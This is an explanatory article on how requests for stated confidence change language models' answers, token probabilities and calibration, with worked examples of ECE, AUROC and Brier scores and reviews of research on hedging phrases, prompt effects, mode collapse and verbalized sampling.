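# What happens when a language model is asked to state its uncertainty

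## What it means to ask a model how sure it is

A confidence request is an instruction in a prompt that asks a language model to say how sure it is. It may ask for a percentage, a phrase such as "likely", or a list of possible answers with a probability for each. The number or phrase the model writes in reply is its stated confidence, which research papers also call verbalized, verbal or linguistic confidence. People use stated confidence to decide which answers to trust and which to check. Many commercial models return only text, so stated confidence is often the only sign of reliability a user can get from the model itself.

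Everything a language model writes depends on the text before it, including any request to state its confidence. Such a request can therefore change the model's answer or forecast as well as add a number to it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

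After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.10, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw.

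The conditioning context of a token is all the text that precedes it: any standing instructions from the developer, the user's question, the confidence request, and whatever the model has already written of its reply. If x stands for the context and the answer consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

P(answer | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The model receives a confidence request as part of x, so adding or rewording the request can change every factor in the product. The model's own earlier output is also part of x. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell tokens it produced from tokens somebody else supplied.

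A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the text plausibly, which may mean answering the question or adding another one, as on an exam sheet. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for the kinds of replies people prefer. A chat template marks which turns are the user's and which are the model's.

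The further training also affects the probabilities. Training a model to predict text teaches it to match how often each continuation occurs, whereas RLHF rewards the replies people like best, so probability concentrates on a few outputs. Kadavath and colleagues found that the answer probabilities of their RLHF models agreed poorly with how often the answers were right. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, which suggests that the tuning had mostly sharpened the distribution. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found a similar deterioration in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta.

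### Forms of confidence request

Five forms recur in research and in everyday use.

| Form | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| A percentage after the answer | "Answer the question, then say how likely your answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%." |
| A percentage before the answer | "Before you answer, say how likely you are to get this question right, from 0% to 100%." |
| A phrase | "Answer the question, then call your answer almost certain, likely, unlikely or almost certainly wrong." |
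| Several guesses with probabilities | "List your four best guesses and give each one a probability." |
| An instruction to consider uncertainties | "Consider the main uncertainties, then give the probability that this bill becomes law by 31 December." |

The meaning of a percentage depends on whether the model gives it before or after its answer. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models that write out reasoning before they answer, treats a percentage at the start as an estimate of the chance that the model will solve the problem. At the end, the reasoning and answer are already in the context, and the percentage estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. In the experiments of *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the later percentage usually predicted correctness slightly better, with the largest gap in mathematics. A percentage at the start also becomes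 part of the context for the answer.

To score a phrase such as "Likely", researchers must first convert it to a numerical value or range. The prompt can set the conversion in advance. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases and gives each a range, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely". Tian and colleagues instead took the values from a survey of 123 people. They then tried a second conversion, which based each phrase's value on how often answers with that phrase had been correct on other questions. For the same phrases from GPT-3.5 on a set of science exam questions, the second conversion cut the calibration error (defined below) from 0.166 to 0.064.

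Requests for a number also vary in scale and wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10, and the word "probability" with the word "confidence". Larger models gave steadier numbers across these variants. Unlike these requests, a request for several guesses makes the model write out rival answers. The instruction to consider uncertainties doesn't have to ask for a confidence, since in a forecast the probability is the answer. It leads the model to write a passage about what is uncertain, and the forecast then depends on that passage.

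The timing of the request matters as much as its wording. Tian and colleagues used one-stage prompts, which ask for the answer and the probability together, and two-stage prompts, which ask for the probability only after the model has answered. Only in a one-stage prompt can the request for a probability influence the answer, because it is already in the context when the model answers, even if the model gives the probability last.

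### Effects on the answer, the probabilities and the number

Asking a model how sure it is can change its answer, the probabilities behind that answer, or the confidence number it reports. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.25. The user then adds "and say how sure you are" to the question.

The answer changes if the model now writes "Sydney". If the probability of "Canberra" instead rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the answer may stay the same. Greedy decoding produces "Canberra" either way, while random sampling produces the wrong answer less often. The stated confidence can also change when the answer and its probability do not. The model might write "Canberra" with the same probability under two versions of the request, but report 80% confidence under one and 95% under the other.

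Researchers have to measure these effects differently. To detect a change in the answer, they have to compare answers with and without the request. If the software draws tokens at random, they also have to repeat the comparison, because two runs of the same prompt can differ by chance. To detect a change in the probabilities, they need the model's output distribution or many repeated samples. They can't infer either change from a higher stated confidence.

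Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, took such measurements on open models, using classification tasks with a fixed set of options. When they removed the confidence request, the probabilities of the options moved little and accuracy did not change. Individual answers may still have changed, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. When they kept the request and put criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks in front of the prompt, the stated confidence rose and tracked the option probabilities less closely.

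### Measures of confidence

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, given the text before them. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities, which shrinks with every token, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71.

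The probability a model assigns to an answer applies to a particular string of words, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" answer the same question, and each takes probability from the other. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives this as its main reason for having models state a number, since a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, however they word it. A string of words can also be probable when the claim it makes is false. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word follows naturally from the last.

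Stated confidence avoids the problem of paraphrase, but the model generates the "90" in "90%" token by token, like any other text. Nothing in that process makes the number equal the probability the model assigns to its answer. Across individual questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two. Researchers also use other measures. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) surveys five families of method, including classifiers trained on a model's internal activations and checks of whether repeated samples agree.

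Whatever its source, a confidence is calibrated if it agrees with how often the answers are right: of all the answers with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

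ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Lower is better. Some papers use bins of equal width and others put an equal number of answers in each, so their figures are not always comparable.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It depends on both calibration and ranking, and lower is better.

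The following ten answers are invented.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | right |
| B | 98% | right |
| C | 96% | wrong |
| D | 95% | right |
| E | 92% | wrong |
| F | 88% | right |
| G | 87% | wrong |
| H | 85% | wrong |
| I | 83% | wrong |
| J | 82% | wrong |

With bins ten points wide, A to E fall in the bin from 90% to 100%. Their average confidence is 96% and three of the five are right, so the gap is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. F to J fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, with an average of 85% and one right answer, a gap of 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Each bin holds half the answers, so

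ECE = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.505.

AUROC compares each of the four right answers with each of the six wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A and B have higher confidence than all six wrong answers, D has higher confidence than five, and F has higher confidence than four. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

This model ranks its answers well by confidence but is badly calibrated. Checking the five least confident answers would catch four of the six errors, but a user who relied on the stated 85% would be wrong most of the time. The Brier score is 0.463, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Subtracting 50 percentage points from every stated confidence doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.875, while ECE drops to 0.145 and the Brier score to 0.208.

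A model can also be well calibrated while its stated confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 40% for all ten answers, ECE would be zero, because four of the ten are right, but AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance. Xiong and colleagues found nearly this case with GPT-4 on school mathematics problems. The model answered 93.6% of them correctly and stated 100% for every answer, so its ECE was 0.064, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

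### History: the papers of 2022 and 2023

The early papers tested models that developers have long since replaced, and their figures belong to the history of the subject.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 175 billion parameters, to state a calibrated confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They labelled about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with GPT-3's measured accuracy on questions of that type, so a type it got right 30% of the time was labelled 30%. They then tested the trained model on other kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for token confidence (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token confidence did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155, and giving every question the same confidence would have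 done as well as the stated ones. The paper showed that a model could learn to state a useful confidence in words, at least on questions similar to those it was trained on.

In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models whether their own answers were true. They had a model answer a question, put the answer into a new prompt as a proposal, and read the probability of the option "True", which they called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With twenty examples, it separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, and did so better in larger models. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. A version that wrote out a percentage showed no major gains in early trials, so they read the prediction from an extra output added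 to the network. After training on trivia questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia, but only 0.606 on a task of completing passages from stories.

Tian and colleagues studied chat models, whose token probabilities were often both distorted by RLHF and unavailable to outsiders. The team estimated a model's probability for its answer by drawing ten samples and measuring the frequency of the most common answer. On general trivia, GPT-4's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the sampled estimates, and GPT-3.5's had 0.068 against 0.140. These comparisons were with sampled frequencies, though the result became known as a win for stated confidence over token probabilities. The advantage also varied by model. Claude 1's stated numbers were worse than its sampled probabilities on two of the three question sets, and Llama 2 improved on some measures but got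 worse on others.

Xiong and colleagues found less favourable results on harder material, including mathematics, law and ethics. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was well below that. Average ECE fell from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, while average AUROC rose only from 0.513 to 0.627. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence. Later work found that whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated can depend on how token confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and stated numbers fixed and changed only the text in front of the answer when reading its token probability. This changed which score was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

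## How the request changes the text the answer depends on

The order in which the question, the confidence request, the answer and the confidence number appear limits which effects the request can have. Within those limits, the instructions around the request often matter more than the request itself.

### The order of the answer and the number

Write q for the question, r for the confidence request, a for the answer and c for the stated confidence. When the prompt contains both q and r and the model gives its number after the answer, the probability of the whole reply is

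P(a, c | q, r) = P(a | q, r) × P(c | q, r, a).

The first factor, the probability of the answer, depends on the request r but not on the stated confidence c, because the model writes the answer before the number. The reply begins with "Canberra" whether "60%" or "95%" comes next. If accuracy rises when a user adds "and say how sure you are", the added words caused the rise, not the number.

The number can still affect later text. Once a model has written "60%", that figure is in its context when it reconsiders or when the user asks another question in the same conversation.

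In a two-stage prompt the product becomes

P(a | q) × P(c | q, a, r).

The request is missing from the first factor, so this arrangement is useful for studying the stated confidence alone. In the experiments in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model first answered a multiple-choice question. A separate call then contained the question, the model's own answer, and a request to state how likely that answer was to be correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a similar second prompt.

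When the model gives the number first, the order of the factors reverses:

P(c, a | q, r) = P(c | q, r) × P(a | q, r, c).

Both ways of splitting the joint probability are valid as mathematics. The order of writing decides which of the factors the model actually computes as it goes along. One prompt in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and only then work through a mathematics problem. The rating can then change the solution. The overall probability of an answer is an average over the numbers the model might have written:

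P(a | q, r) = Σ_c P(c | q, r) × P(a | q, r, c).

Suppose that, for one question, a model writes "90%" half the time and "50%" the other half, then answers correctly with probability 0.70 after "90%" and 0.60 after "50%". The number causes this difference of 0.10, because the question and the request are the same in both cases. To measure such an effect, researchers have to run the same question many times or write the number into the context themselves. Comparing different questions would mislead them because models tend to give higher numbers on easier questions, so high numbers and right answers would go together even if the number had no effect on the answer.

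Many current models also write reasoning text before they answer. With z for the reasoning, and the number at the end, the product has three factors:

P(z | q, r) × P(a | q, r, z) × P(c | q, r, z, a).

The request can now change the answer in two ways, either directly or by changing the reasoning that the answer follows from.

### A simplified model: mixtures of text

The equations show where the request can act, but not whether it makes the right answer more or less probable. A simple account starts from the variety of text that a model learns to predict. A question about geography might open an encyclopedia entry, a worked exam solution, a forum thread or a joke, and each of these tends to continue differently. On this account the model's output is a mixture, and the request shifts weight between the kinds of text in it. With k for the kind of text,

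P(a | q, r) = Σ_k P(k | q, r) × P(a | q, k).

The request appears only in the weights P(k | q, r). This assumes that the request doesn't change how each kind of text answers the question.

Take two kinds, with invented numbers. Careful text gives the right answer 80% of the time and casual text 50%. Without a confidence request, careful text has a weight of 0.3, so the chance of a right answer is

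0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59.

People who say how sure they are may also be people who check their facts. If the request raises the weight of careful text to 0.6, the chance becomes

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68.

Accuracy rises from 59% to 68%, although the model has learned nothing new and has not examined its answer.

The same mechanism can lower accuracy. People also talk about doubt when a question is hard or looks like a trick. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France. Text that treats this as an easy question gives "Paris" 90% of the time, while text that treats it as a hard one gives "Paris" only 40% of the time, because it looks for a less obvious answer. If the talk of doubt raises the weight of the second kind from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of "Paris" falls from

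0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

to

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65.

With two kinds of text, the change in accuracy equals the change in weight multiplied by the difference between the two accuracies. In the first case, accuracy rises by 9 points (0.3 × 0.30), and in the second it falls by 15 points (0.3 × −0.50). If both kinds of text give an answer equally often, the request doesn't change how often the model gives that answer, however much weight it shifts. Under greedy decoding, a shift in weight changes accuracy only on questions where it makes a different answer the most probable.

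A neural network has no separate parts for careful and casual text, so the weights this account gives to each are a convenience and can't be read from the network. Accuracy alone can't test the account, because a rise could be explained by saying that the request signalled careful text, and a fall by saying that it signalled a hard question. The account is informative only if there is separate evidence about the kind of text in which a phrase occurs.

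### Phrases of certainty and doubt

Some of that evidence comes from *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which placed phrases of certainty or doubt between a question and its answer. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and the model would supply the next words. The experiment tested 50 phrases on four sets of trivia questions, using models that are now outdated, mainly GPT-3. Because the phrases are the opening words of an answer rather than requests for confidence, the experiment shows how such words affect the rest of the answer.

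Phrases of doubt led to better answers than phrases of certainty, with average accuracy of 47% against 40% across the four sets. On one set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "know" and "realize", accounted for much of the loss. On questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" but 100% after many other phrases.

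The pattern was weaker but still present in GPT-4, the strongest model tested, which answered 82.2% of questions correctly after hedges and 79.3% after phrases that stress certainty. GPT-3's figures were 46.8% and 39.2%. Ada, the smallest of the six models, was the only one to answer less accurately after hedges, and the difference was small.

Phrases expressing doubt did not generally beat a plain prompt, however. On the set where the "double check" phrase reached 56%, the bare question followed by "A:" reached 63%. The phrase "Online says it's" reached 66%, even though the model had looked nothing up. Across all the models and question sets, six of the 50 phrases beat the plain prompt by a statistically significant margin. Much of the gap between doubt and certainty therefore arose because phrases expressing certainty made the answers worse.

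To explain the gap, Zhou and colleagues searched for such phrases in the part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, that comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, with 436 occurrences compared with 222 in questions. People who asked for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who gave help softened their corrections with "I think". A phrase of certainty may therefore have made the text look more like a question from someone who didn't know the answer.

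This kind of evidence could support the mixture account because the counts come from the text and not from the model's accuracy. It is still indirect, since the Pile stands in for GPT-3's own training data and a match between two patterns doesn't prove that one caused the other. The team did rule out the possibility that the better phrases were simply more common, because a phrase's predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

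The researchers also inserted percentages, as in "I'm 90% sure it's". This resembles having the model state a number before its answer, except that the researchers chose the number. Accuracy usually peaked when the inserted number was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the right answer had a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%", the opposite of what the literal meaning of the numbers would suggest. In a sample of 100 passages from the Pile that contained "100%", 44 used it with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. The inserted number apparently changed the answer because of how people use that number in ordinary writing, not because of its value as a probability.

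### The same answers under different prompts

Zhou and colleagues let the answers vary with the phrase, whereas Kim and Kang held each answer fixed, which shows how a prompt changes the probability of one particular string of words. Kim and Kang tested five instruction-tuned open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 questions.

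Each model first answered under a confidence prompt taken from Tian and colleagues, which asks for a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, on two lines marked "Guess:" and "Probability:". The researchers then put the same answer after different texts and computed its token confidence in each, as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The bare version of the text was only the question followed by "Answer:", and the full version was the confidence prompt that had produced the answer.

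Across the 20 combinations, token confidence for the same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the confidence prompt. AUROC rose in every combination, on average from 0.568, not far above chance, to 0.757. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so the prompt must have changed the ranking, moving right answers above wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Calibration did not improve along with the ranking. Average token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the confidence prompt. Mean ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because overconfidence replaced underconfidence. Which prompt gave better calibration depended on the model's accuracy. The confidence prompt did better in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

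Part of the rise comes from how the researchers chose the answers. They used greedy decoding under the confidence prompt, so the answers were bound to have high probabilities there. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short guess. The probabilities of these answers also rose, from 0.157 after the bare question to 0.545 after the confidence prompt. Most of the increase therefore does not depend on which prompt produced the answers, although those from the confidence prompt gained more.

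Comparing the two sets also shows that the prompt changed what the models wrote. When a model answered the same question under both prompts, its two answers differed on 59.5% of questions. The models used greedy decoding, so random token sampling doesn't explain the difference. The 59.5% includes answers that differed only in wording.

These results don't yet show that the request for a probability was responsible, because the confidence prompt differs from a bare question in other ways too. It also asks for a guess, tells the model to keep it as short as possible and write nothing else, and gives a template for the output. To separate the effects, the researchers added the parts of the prompt one at a time and also varied the label directly in front of the answer. All the figures below are for the same fixed answers.

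| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence after "Answer:" | Mean token confidence after "Guess:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Short guess with output template | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt, with request for a probability | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

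The instruction to give only a short guess has by far the largest effect. With the label "Answer:", it raises mean token confidence from 0.185 to 0.562 and AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, though this prompt doesn't mention confidence. Requesting a probability, the difference between the last two rows, raises token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 after "Guess:" but only from 0.608 to 0.612 after "Answer:". AUROC stays the same within the margin of error after "Guess:" and falls by 0.033 after "Answer:". These effects depend on the order in which one adds the parts, so they aren't fixed shares of the total.

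A likely reason for the large step is that chat models tend to reply to a bare question in full sentences. After "What is the capital of Australia?", the model may put most of its probability on "The", as the start of "The capital of Australia is Canberra." "Canberra" then has a low probability as the first word, even if the model would almost certainly name it a few words later. The instruction to give only a short guess rules out the full sentence. The probability is then split mostly between different answers, so it has more to do with whether the answer is right. That would explain why the ranking improves as well as the level.

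Results from other models fit this reading. The shift was at least as large in four bigger instruction-tuned models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so an instruction to be brief should affect them less. Many of their replies also had to be discarded for ignoring the format, which makes those figures less certain.

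Because the shift is this large, a token-confidence threshold for accepting answers has to come from the same prompt as the answers it will filter, including any instruction about length. Kim and Kang fitted a curve that converts token confidence into a probability of being right under one prompt, then applied it under the other. In all 20 combinations, and in both directions, the transferred curve gave a worse Brier score than one fitted under the prompt in use.

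### Removing only the request

Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the request. They ran eight classification tasks on 30 open models, with and without a request for a confidence from 0 to 10. In both versions, the models chose from a fixed set of options. The number of options varied by task, so the researchers corrected accuracy for guessing. With K options, the corrected value is (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Base models received the request in two wordings.

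| Models and prompt | Corrected accuracy | Mean token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, first wording of the request | 0.405 | 0.569 |
| Base models, second wording of the request | 0.413 | 0.596 |
| Base models, no request | 0.405 | 0.617 |
| Instruction-tuned models, with request | 0.367 | 0.875 |
| Instruction-tuned models, no request | 0.370 | 0.881 |

The request made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. In base models, both wordings of the request lowered token confidence by a small but statistically significant amount. In instruction-tuned models, the difference in token confidence was 0.006, well within what chance would produce.

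The larger drop in base models, from 0.617 to 0.569, probably overstates the effect of the request because, in the sample prompts, the first wording opens with a paragraph on the answer format and the meaning of the scale, which the version without a request omits. The second wording adds only a short question about the answer and the score after each item, and confidence scores in the examples, so its drop, from 0.617 to 0.596, is a better estimate of the request's effect. The two wordings differ by 0.027, so the phrasing of the request mattered about as much as its presence.

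The lower token confidence in base models could come from the mixture effect, if talk of confidence makes a question look harder. It could also come from the worked examples. Each prompt for a base model contained two solved questions, and when the prompt asked for confidence, the examples came with scores of 5 and 6 out of 10 in the first wording and 4 and 5 in the second. A model continuing a series of half-confident answers might spread its own probabilities more evenly. However, the drop was smaller for the wording with the lower example scores, which counts against a simple version of this idea. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, but the practical effect was slight because accuracy stayed the same.

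These small changes are compatible with the jump from 0.149 to 0.732 in Kim and Kang's experiment, which is the difference between a bare question and a prompt that restricts the form of the answer. Zhang and colleagues restricted the form in both versions, using instructions for the tuned models and worked examples for the base models. Their test is closer to the last step in Kim and Kang's table, where only the request for a probability is new and the change was also small.

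They also measured token confidence differently. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the tokens for the permitted options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. This discards any probability on other openings, such as "The" or "I think", so a change in the form of the reply can greatly change the direct measure without affecting the rescaled one. Suppose that, after a bare question with two options, a model gives (a) a probability of 0.12 and (b) 0.03, with the remaining 0.85 on the openings of full sentences. An instruction to reply with a letter raises them to 0.72 and 0.18. Measured directly, the confidence in (a) rises from 0.12 to 0.72, but after rescaling it is 0.80 both times, since 0.12 / 0.15 and 0.72 / 0.90 are equal.

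Kim and Kang also tried a multiple-choice format, in which even the prompt without a confidence request asked for a single letter. For four of the five models, switching to the confidence prompt changed the ECE comparison between stated and token confidence by at most 0.057. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other. A fixed format removes most of the effect in most models, but the exception is too large to assume the same of an untested model.

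### A request that displaced the task

Asking for confidence can also ruin the answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions under each of two confidence prompts, with greedy decoding. The first prompt told the model that it was answering trivia questions and should state its confidence as a percentage after its answer. The second asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

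Under the first prompt, the seven models that later collapsed answered between 59% and 76% of questions correctly. Under the second, five of them answered only between 0.2% and 4.2% correctly. The other two often gave replies that the software could not interpret. Only 30.7% of Llama 3.1's replies were usable, and 65.2% of those were correct. For a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, 13.5% of replies were usable, and 25.4% of those were correct.

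Cacioli reports in the abstract that accuracy fell below 5% in six models, but the results table shows five. The sixth is presumably the reasoning model, which answered 18 of 524 questions correctly (3.4%) if unusable replies count as wrong. Counted the same way, Llama 3.1 scored 20%.

The wording of the second prompt suggests a simple explanation. It instructs the model to classify its confidence according to "how likely the answer above is to be correct", and to give no reasoning or explanation. There was no answer above, and the prompt as printed included no request for one. A model that followed it literally would write "Almost certain" and stop, which counts as a wrong answer to a trivia question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used the same instruction where it makes sense, in a later prompt that showed the question and the answer the model had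 already given. In the factorization, the instruction was written for P(c | q, a, r), where an answer exists, but Cacioli's models received it before they had produced one.

Cacioli attributes the collapse to this particular prompt, not to verbal categories in general, and names the ten-class format, the labels and the ban on reasoning as possible causes. The collapse shows how completely a request can change the answers when it replaces the task. It is not evidence that the models became less able to answer trivia questions, or that considering their own confidence confused them. The experiment also cannot show whether the percentage prompt helped or harmed accuracy, because none of the seven models answered the questions without a confidence request.

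## Asking for several answers with probabilities

Asking a model for five answers and a probability for each gets it to state its confidence, but also changes the task. This has the most effect on open questions, such as a request for a joke, where many answers are acceptable but a tuned model tends to repeat one.

### Why tuned models repeat themselves

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model received the same request for a joke about cars five times and always replied that the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. Researchers call this tendency of tuned models to repeat the most typical output "mode collapse". *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) recorded an early case, in which 909 of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were identical to one of 25 jokes.

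Models also repeat themselves when asked for random numbers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. When they ruled out 42, 52% of the replies were 37. Five other tuned models also each gave one number disproportionately often. According to *PRISM* (2026), this repetition makes rarer but better answers hard to find, because drawing more samples turns up the same few answers.

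Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace mode collapse to the people whose ratings guide RLHF. Psychologists have found that people prefer familiar, predictable text. If raters share this preference, the reward for a reply y is

r(y) = u(y) + α log P_base(y),

where u is how useful the reply is, P_base is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text (a noise term is left out here). RLHF maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

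P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When replies are equally useful, only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, and γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is four times β, then γ is 5, and the tuned probabilities are about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The tuned model would tell the most typical joke nearly every time, even though no rater thought it was funnier than the others.

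To test for this preference, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings, where both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to score the more typical reply as more helpful, and the fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. The fit used per-token probabilities, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so the result supports a positive α but doesn't show how much sharpening to expect.

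Preference ratings can't be the whole cause. The same paper measured the diversity of poems at successive stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model, with diversity defined as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of texts. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example replies, and 10.8% after training on preferences, so the larger drop came before the preference stage. Jang and colleagues also found worse sampling in the tuned version of Mistral-7B than in its base version, although public descriptions of its tuning mention no RLHF. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not worsen sampling in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training models to follow instructions seems to narrow their output, and raters' preference for typical text probably narrows it further.

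### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a prompt called verbalized sampling to get around mode collapse. They tell the model to sample five possible responses to the user's request at random from the full distribution and give each a numeric probability. In a variant, they request only responses with probabilities below 0.10, to bring out unusual ones. The model writes all five responses and their probabilities in one reply. Software then separates the responses and either draws one according to the stated probabilities or keeps them all.

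For the request about cars, the list contained five different jokes, including one about a sheep that drives a "Lamb-orghini". The jokes vary partly because the model has the first joke in its context when it writes the second, and lists of five jokes seldom repeat one. Five separate requests don't include the earlier jokes, so each can lead to the same joke.

The paper's explanation is that a model collapses to different typical replies for different prompts. A request for one joke typically gets a familiar joke, while a request for a distribution typically gets a varied list whose probabilities can approximate those of the base model. The paper's proof shows that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly if it contained every possible reply with the right probability, but it doesn't show that models write the right probabilities.

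In the creative writing tests, the software kept every listed text rather than drawing one according to the stated probabilities, so the gains come from what the models wrote. Across 30 texts per topic for each method, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with separate requests. To measure the effect of the list alone, another condition asked for five jokes without probabilities. The figures below are averages over the ten models in the joke test. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality.

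| Request | Diversity | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One joke at a time | 30.0% | 84.0 |
| Five jokes | 57.5% | 83.9 |
| Five jokes with probabilities | 62.5% | 82.8 |

The list accounts for 27.5 of the 32.5 points gained. Quality fell by about one point on average, but by nearly eight for Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate test on poems, longer lists were more diverse but somewhat lower in quality.

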